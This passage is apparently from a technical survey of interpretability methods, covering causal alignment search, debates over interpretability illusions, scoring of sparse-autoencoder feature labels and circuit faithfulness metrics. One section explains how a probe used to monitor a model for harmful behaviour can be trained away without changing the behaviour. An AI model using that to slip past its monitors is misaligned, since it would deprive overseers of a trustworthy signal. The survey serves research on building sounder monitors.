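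(−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

The total is 1.88, and the network answers yes as predicted. The explanation was right, but the first input was spread across both neurons.

There are 16 possible pairs of base and source. Editing the direction produces the predicted output for all 16, and editing the neuron does so for 15 (94%). But an unedited model would score 12 out of 16 (75%), because the predicted output differs from the original in only four pairs. Editing the neuron produces the predicted output for three of those four. Reports of interchange accuracy should therefore include the unedited model's score.

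In a large model nobody can guess R. Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Write the explanation as a small algorithm, and choose a layer and a number of directions.
2. For each pair, use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after the swap.
3. Make the swap with the current R and measure how far the model's output is from that prediction.
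4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error, keeping the model's own weights fixed.
5. Score the finished R on pairs that played no part in training it.

A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions to use.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair, the search reached 100% interchange accuracy in the first layer, while the best alignment with ordinary neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. However, these scores were measured on the same data used to learn R, so they could be too high.

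A search this flexible can also find structure that training didn't create. On an untrained network, its interchange accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was very large. Even a perfect score doesn't show what the directions represent. In a BERT model that predicts whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", the search found directions for that relation with 100% accuracy. A second search split those directions almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model had stored both words rather than the relation between them.

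### States the model never produces

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model computes on real inputs. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), with (1, 0) and (0, 1) both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between activations will eventually produce activations outside the normal range, for almost any shape that range takes. They also found such activations when they tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search. This divergence doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on later layers. But if it switches on a pathway that real inputs leave inactive, the output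 may change as predicted for the wrong reason.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty for edited activations that diverge from normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

### The interpretability illusion and its critics

Makelov and colleagues had already shown how an inactive pathway can produce a convincing result. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output, using three hidden units:

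hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4). Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit unchanged, adds only the part of this difference along v, which is (2, 2, 0). The edited activation is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produced this output by using variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which makes it look as though v carries the input when it doesn't.

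They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that the next weights cancel.

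| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

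Replacing the whole perceptron activation did not reduce the preference, but replacing one direction within it reduced the preference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. The residual-stream direction kept its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the connected-part check to the small network's third unit, which plainly carries the input. The unit kept only 20% of its effect, so the check would reject a correct answer.

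That figure depends on using the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the projection formula requires, the third unit and the misleading direction both keep their full effect, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions, and they base their case on GPT-2 instead.

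On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues reproduced the main results, with an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the perceptron and 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failed search, so they see no finding to call an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that removing half of the model's preference for an answer matters even if few answers change. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

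Both sides' concerns support testing R on unseen pairs, reporting how many answers change, and replacing the whole component for comparison. If intervening on a direction has a large effect but replacing the component that contains it has none, the direction may be acting through a normally inactive pathway. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the later work with Grant, which treats such pathways as a real threat to some claims.

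### Whether an alarm needs a causal test

A probe that monitors a model only has to go off when there is danger, whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. Similarly, a smoke alarm works even though smoke doesn't cause fire. Smoke would fail a necessity test, because blowing it away would not put the fire out. A probe can detect phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer even though BERT may not use them there.

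This argument is right when a probe is used only for detection and conditions are stable. Held-out accuracy is then enough, and failing a causal test is no reason to discard the probe.

The argument is weaker when the correlation may break. People trust smoke alarms partly because they know when fire produces smoke and when it doesn't, but few probes are understood that well. Suppose a developer trains a model further and penalises it whenever the probe detects harmful behaviour. If the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads, training can erase the signal without changing the behaviour. Erasing the signal is more likely to disrupt the behaviour if it depends on that direction, although training could also move the computation elsewhere in the model. Whether probes that pass causal tests hold up better on new data has to be tested separately.

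A causal test is also necessary if someone will use the tool to change the model, because a tool that detects a feature well may be poor at controlling it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, edited four language models using probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools, and checked whether the text changed as intended and remained coherent. Success varied between features and models. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the change in the prompt worked better.

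Claims about why a model acted need causal evidence too. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the expert's supposed opinion raised the rate of the wrong answer by about 64 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 30 in the 1-billion one. The opinion was almost equally easy to decode from both, with R² of 0.96 and 0.94, so decoding accuracy would not have shown that its effect was about twice as large in the 3-billion-parameter model.

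### Matching the claim to the evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply them to refusal, and stress that evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

| Level | Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | A probe tested on labelled prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
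| Intervention | Changing this activation changes how often the model refuses | Edits on many prompts, with matched controls | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | The model would have refused this particular prompt if the activation had been different | An edited run of the same prompt | Whether the same holds for any other prompt |

Using a probe as an alarm requires only the first kind of claim, plus a reason to expect the association to last. Steering the model requires the second kind, and investigating a single harmful answer usually requires the third.

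Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An analyst can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. But analysts usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To find out, they need an edit that changes only that recognition. Canby and colleagues ran a much simpler test, with only two grammatical properties, and even the best edit did not fully separate them.

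## Checking the labels given to features

Because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, a language model usually writes their labels. Each label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature. Researchers usually test it with another held-out score, but on some versions of the test a simple rule can score well without using the label.

### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to sparse autoencoders:

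1. Run the model on a large sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature activates.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts the feature's activations on other passages.

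There are three common ways to do the third step. To illustrate them, we can use an example from the research group EleutherAI, a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and assume that its label describes it correctly.

In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the true activations on "Please don't stop now" are 0, 0, 6 and 2, counting each word as one token, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.94.

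In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and picks the ones that activate the feature. It should pick "I won't stop trying" but not "The museum opens at nine".

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. If the marked tokens are in capitals, the scorer should accept "I won't STOP trying" and reject "The MUSEUM opens at nine".

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

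A label that is too broad can do well on these tests. The label "the word 'stop'" covers every passage that activates the feature in the example, and random text seldom contains the word. If a test has 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, and two of the random ones contain "stop", a scorer that applied this label perfectly would get 198 of 200 right. If all 100 non-activating passages contained "stop" in some other use, such as "bus stop", the scorer would get only 100 right.

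Labels can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly describe those passages well but do worse on passages that activate it more weakly. A test that samples only strong activations would not reveal the problem.

### Good scores without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. The tests are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features.

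The website cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of these passages the peak falls on the ninth token, at the centre. The marks on activating passages therefore almost always include the centre token. The marks on other passages almost never do, and there are more of them, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Two rules that ignore both the label and the text can exploit these differences:

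| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models using the label | 0.838 |
| Accept if the centre token is marked | 0.979 |
| Accept unless the number of marks matches that on non-activating passages | 0.969 |

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. If the marks on non-activating passages were in random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and its lead would no longer be statistically significant. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on their positions.

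The language models probably did not use the centre-token shortcut, since they were usually right when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases for each scorer. Chen also found no proof that the shortcuts change which features rank highest. But a score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label scores 0.979.

A scorer trained on such passages can learn to depend on their layout. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from the labels and the website's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained with blank labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

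To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. The best fixed position then had a correlation of only 0.015 with the true activations. These are the simulation scores on 49 features:

| Scorer | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

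The labels contain a modest amount of information about the features. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in activations, though a better scorer might get more from the same labels. Jev had scored 0.478 on the website's passages, but those passages were also shorter, so the shortcut may not account for the whole difference between the two scores.

The remedy for fuzzing is to draw the marks on activating and non-activating passages from the same distribution. A rule that uses only the marks then accepts both kinds of passage with the same probability p. It is right on a fraction p of the activating passages and 1 − p of the others, so its balanced accuracy is (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it.

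A simulation test that mixes strongly activating passages with random ones allows another shortcut. A scorer can get a good correlation by predicting high values on every token of the strongly activating passages, without knowing which tokens matter. The data OpenAI released with the 2023 study lists the most strongly activating passages first, so predicting activity on every token of the first five passages scored 0.227. GPT-4, which used the labels and did not see the order, scored 0.160. Chen therefore recommends reporting how much of the correlation comes from differences between tokens within a passage. For Jev on natural text, those differences accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331 correlation.

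Chen found that, in the software Paulo and colleagues released, 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature had also been used to write its label, so they were not held out.

### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied labels that experts had written for 722 features of two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

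Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features (2^2.85).

McCann gives a short proof that detection scores can't reveal the problem:

1. A detection score depends only on the label and on the record of which test passages activate the feature.
2. Suppose two features have the same label and activate on the same test passages.
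3. Then everything that goes into the score is the same for both, so their scores are equal.

The label could therefore score perfectly on both features without distinguishing them. The proof describes an extreme case, since real features with the same label seldom activate on exactly the same passages. But substantial overlap is enough to give both features high scores.

Shared labels do no harm if the aim is to find plural nouns and any of the 101 features will do. They matter for a claim about one particular feature, such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb". The experts' notes show that some of these features activate mainly in algebra or scientific text, and others predict words such as "are" and "were". The experts may also have reused labels on purpose, to group similar features. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much but did not test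 this.

McCann proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. For each feature, the analyst finds its neighbours, the features that activate on the most similar passages. The scorer then rates how well the label fits two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the first passage gets the higher rating. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. Nobody has yet reported how real labels do on this test.

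### Features that miss matching text

Passages that activate a feature can't show what the feature misses. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may activate only on harmful requests and still miss half of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of text similar to those passages that also activates the feature.

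To measure it, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write 10 new ones like them. They then counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They did not use labels, so a wrong label could not affect the result.

In the widest autoencoder tested, with about a million features, 1,347 of the sampled features had an automatic label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain the misses. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

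Most features had high sensitivity, but the average fell as autoencoders got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if algebra has its own feature. The true averages could be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that depend on long contexts. In the widest autoencoders, their filters removed 79% of features.

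An alarm that relies on a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 misses about half the text it should catch, even when that text closely resembles the feature's known examples.

### Scores and labels that depend on the data

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 features while changing one part of the process at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

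reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature across runs)

A value near 1 means that differences in score mostly reflect differences between features, and a value near 0 means that they mostly reflect the choice of run. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for a small model, Pythia-160M, and then for a larger one, Apertus-8B:

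| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Average scores hide this instability. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. With simulation and detection scoring, the ten best features on one random set of passages overlapped with the ten best on another at a rate equal to or barely above chance. An analyst who picks the features with the best-scoring labels for closer study may therefore be picking features that scored well by chance.

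Averaging scores over several random choices can make them more reliable. With K choices, the reliability of the average is K × r/(1 + (K − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of a score from one choice. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, detection would need about 14 choices on the small model and 40 on the larger one. For simulation, r is around zero, so averaging would not help.

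Fuzzing's scores were unstable even when only the label's wording changed, which is hard to reconcile with their good agreement with human ratings. The two studies used different models and autoencoders, which may explain the discrepancy. Detection is still the safer default because its passages have no marks to exploit and its scores were the most stable overall.

A low value in the first row of the table may not be an error, since a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported that a neuron in BERT can appear to encode a single simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. One cause is that common corpora contain only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a label that fits a neuron's activations in one corpus may miss what activates it elsewhere. Combinations of neurons, which are directions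 in the model's activation space, can mislead in the same way. Sparse autoencoder features are also directions, so the problem may affect them too.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A label written from activating passages describes a feature's input. Its effect on the model's output can be something else, because different weights determine the two. In a sparse autoencoder, the strength f of a feature with direction d is

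f = σ(e·h + c)

Here h is the activation, e is a list of input weights, c is a constant, and σ is a function that sets most results to zero. The feature contributes f × d to the rebuilt activation. So e determines when the feature activates, and d determines what it passes on to later layers.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) examines both sides using the weights alone. For the output side, it compares d with the weights the model uses to score each possible next token. Tokens whose weights point in a similar direction to d become more likely when the feature is active. This covers only the feature's direct effect on the scores, and the layers in between can change the result.

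Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description fits the text that activates it. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore also gave labels an effect score, which measures how much easier a label is to guess from text the model wrote with the feature turned up than from its normal text. Features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower effect scores on average, so a good score on one is no reason to expect a good score on the other.

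The neuron labels from 2023 had failed a similar test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked whether each neuron activated on all and only the text its label described, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model used that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts.

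In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain why observation alone can't establish how editing an activation would change the output. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are equal on every natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but adding 1 to the first number alone leaves the output unchanged. Natural text can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ there. The paper also proves a more general result. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which the observed ones never vary, observations determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect, unless the analyst assumes more about the model. The same limit applies to a label written from activating passages, because it is based only on observations.

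The model itself supplies the missing information. Its gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation, so for a small edit

predicted effect = change in activation · gradient

Guo and colleagues tested this on features of four models in tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that activate only on earlier tokens. Those predictions counted as wrong, which is why the probes did worse than coin flips.

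In one example, chosen after the results were known, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

Gradients are reliable only for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's largest natural activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its size in most cases.

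### A procedure for checking a label

The steps below start with the tests that take the least work. Steps 1 to 5 test what activates the feature, and step 6 tests what the feature does.

1. **Shuffle the labels.** Score each feature with its own label and with another feature's label on the same passages. Also score the best rule that ignores labels, such as one based on token position. The real label should clearly beat both. Running the whole process on a randomly initialised network, as with probes, shows whether training has anything to do with the score.

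2. **Use natural text.** Cut passages at random positions, include weak activations as well as strong ones, and average over several random choices of passages. Keep the marker that the model expects at the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the website's values, compared with 0.98 when it was there.

3. **Write new text from the label.** Have a language model write one set of passages from the label and another from activating examples, as Tian and colleagues did. If only the second set activates the feature, the label is probably wrong or too broad. If neither does, the feature probably has low sensitivity.

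4. **Add near misses.** For the label "requests for help with a cyberattack", these could be questions about defending a network or about the history of hacking. Passages that activate similar features are also useful. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this step with an agent that proposes competing labels and writes prompts to tell them apart. It produced better labels than a single attempt did.

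5. **Try another corpus.** The choice can decide whether a feature appears at all. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never activated on their web sample, but only 1% never activated on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. For safety work, the new corpus should include unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

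6. **Intervene.** Write down the effect that the label predicts, then remove or strengthen the feature and compare the result with matched random edits. A feature that will serve only as an alarm can skip this step. Test several contexts, because *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) warns that the same feature can have different effects in different ones.

A large effect in step 6 may still come from an accident of the autoencoder's training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one damaged the model's output. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. In models like GPT-2, most of the variation in activations lies along one direction, and an autoencoder can rebuild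 that direction from many different sets of features whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature from the set breaks the cancellation and damages the output. The two Gemma models they tested did not have this problem. For other models, the analyst should check that the feature reappears in a second autoencoder before attributing its effect to the model.

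## Checking a circuit explanation

A circuit explanation is a larger claim than a feature label because it covers which components produce a behaviour and what each contributes. Its faithfulness score is causal evidence, but that evidence can be weak because the score depends on which prompts researchers average over and how they disable the rest of the model.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit that later researchers have studied most. It explains how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary":

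1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this to steer the last group of heads away from "John".
3. The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, but it also relies on the multilayer perceptrons, which Wang and colleagues left running. When they disabled all the perceptrons after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

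They measured the behaviour as the model's logit (its raw score) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes information about which name occurs twice. The circuit then scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

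Later studies usually also subtract the score of an empty circuit, in which the analyst has replaced everything:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

If the empty circuit scored 0, the faithfulness here would be 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. If it scored 1.00, we would subtract that point from both scores because it needs no circuit, and the faithfulness would be 2.10/2.56 = 0.82. Faithfulness can go above 1 if the circuit outscores the full model and below 0 if it scores lower than the empty circuit.

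A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads do little while the name movers work, so a faithfulness test can miss them. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the task. To test this, the analyst removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model:

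incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

The result should be small for every K within the circuit. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Removing random sets, or whole groups such as the name movers, gave small differences. A search that picked heads one at a time to widen the difference found sets that raised it to 3.09, nearly the model's whole score.

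Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For each component, the analyst looks for a set K of other components in the circuit such that removing the component after K substantially changes the circuit's score. The analyst removes K first because a backup in K could otherwise hide the component's contribution. Removing each head in the circuit this way changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score, which is a low bar.

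Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the right name less likely. Its score differed from the full model's by about 0.1, while the 26-head circuit's score differed by 0.46. An analyst choosing by faithfulness would pick the simpler circuit, even though removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

### Averages that hide failures

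All the test sentences came from 15 templates with the same plot, in which one of two people gives something to the other. New sentences from these templates would differ only in their names, places and objects, so testing on them has the same limits as testing a probe on a random split of its dataset.

An average over them can also hide large errors. Suppose that the full model scores 3.5 on every prompt, and that the circuit does too much on half of them and the wrong thing on the rest:

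| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John" | 3.5 | −0.7 | −20% |
| "John and Mary … John" | 3.5 | 7.7 | 220% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |

The average is perfect even though the circuit favours the wrong name on half the prompts. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt would give 120 percentage points, because every prompt is off by that amount.

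Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a milder version of this in the real circuit. The circuit recovered systematically more of the score when John came first in the sentence than when Mary did. The share recovered also varied widely between individual prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the task as a whole but was active only on sentences with John first.

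Some of the most alarming percentages are harmless, however. Miller and colleagues saw circuits recover tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced such extremes to division by a number close to zero. If the full model scores 0.02 on a prompt and the circuit scores 0.42, the circuit recovers 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.40. If they score 4.00 and 3.20, the circuit recovers 80%, but the difference is twice as large. In their experiments, prompts with small full-model scores tended to have the worst ratios and the smallest raw differences. But if a circuit picks the wrong name where the full model strongly prefers the right one, the error is not due to a small denominator. An analyst should therefore report both the ratio and the raw difference.

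The order of averaging and dividing matters for the same reason. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing the scores for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures for the same circuit with the second.

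### How the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues also varied how they disabled the rest of the model. An analyst can replace a head's whole output, which affects every later component, or only what the head sends along one connection, called an edge.

| Change to the method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
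| Make replacements at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average activation from more sentences | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at particular token positions, so a test that replaces edges and distinguishes between token positions fits their claim best. That test gave a median well above 100%. Had they used it, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

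Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages changes what the circuit must contain. An average keeps whatever is the same in every sentence, including the information that the next word should be a name. Zeros remove that too, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model produce a name. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing the same neurons' activations with zeros and with activations from other inputs gave completely conflicting results. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be called the best for a set of prompts unless the analyst also states the replacement method and the metric.

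These choices affect which circuit an automatic search finds, as well as its score. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible explanations of the same model under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came from early, middle or late layers, and from few or many components.

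Two statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that many components in the early layers were responsible, and the next (28%) was that a few components in the late layers were. The choice of metric was the most influential setting, but making every analyst use the same metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search therefore does better than chance, but more than a quarter of pairs still differ on where in the model the behaviour happens.

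### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

A more demanding test is to take a circuit found on one version of a task and try it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 32 versions of four tasks. For the Mary-and-John task, they swapped the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person or a filler sentence, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X".

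They used 600 prompts from each version to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, and 200 others to test it. To see whether the circuit from version A works on version B, they computed

shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

A small shortfall could be due to chance, so they set a noise floor for each version. They drew two random samples, with replacement, from that version's 200 test prompts, scored the version's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. A transfer failed only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors. For example, with floors of 0.05 and 0.06, a drop from 0.90 to 0.86 would not count as a failure, but a drop to 0.80 would. The median floor was 0.056.

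The table counts pairs of versions across three models, GPT-2 Small and two with seven to eight billion parameters:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

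Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, and only 3 of 21 did for the name task. A one-way transfer may mean one version needs everything the other needs and more, or that two mechanisms partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Replacing names with labels like "Person X" was one change that prevented transfer in both directions.

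The noise floor accounts only for random variation in the test prompts. A different set of 600 discovery prompts might have produced a different circuit, so some of the smaller failures may come from the search. To measure variation from the discovery prompts, Wu and colleagues ran the search on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source and compared the circuits.

They also reduced it by changing how the search scores each edge. The usual method, which Rai and colleagues used, moves the input gradually from an altered prompt to the real one, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, the rate at which the output responds to that activation. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first half while the activation stays still, and 0 in the second half while the activation rises by 2. The usual score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, although the activation never affected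 the output. Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient by the change at each step, which gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. Their circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more.

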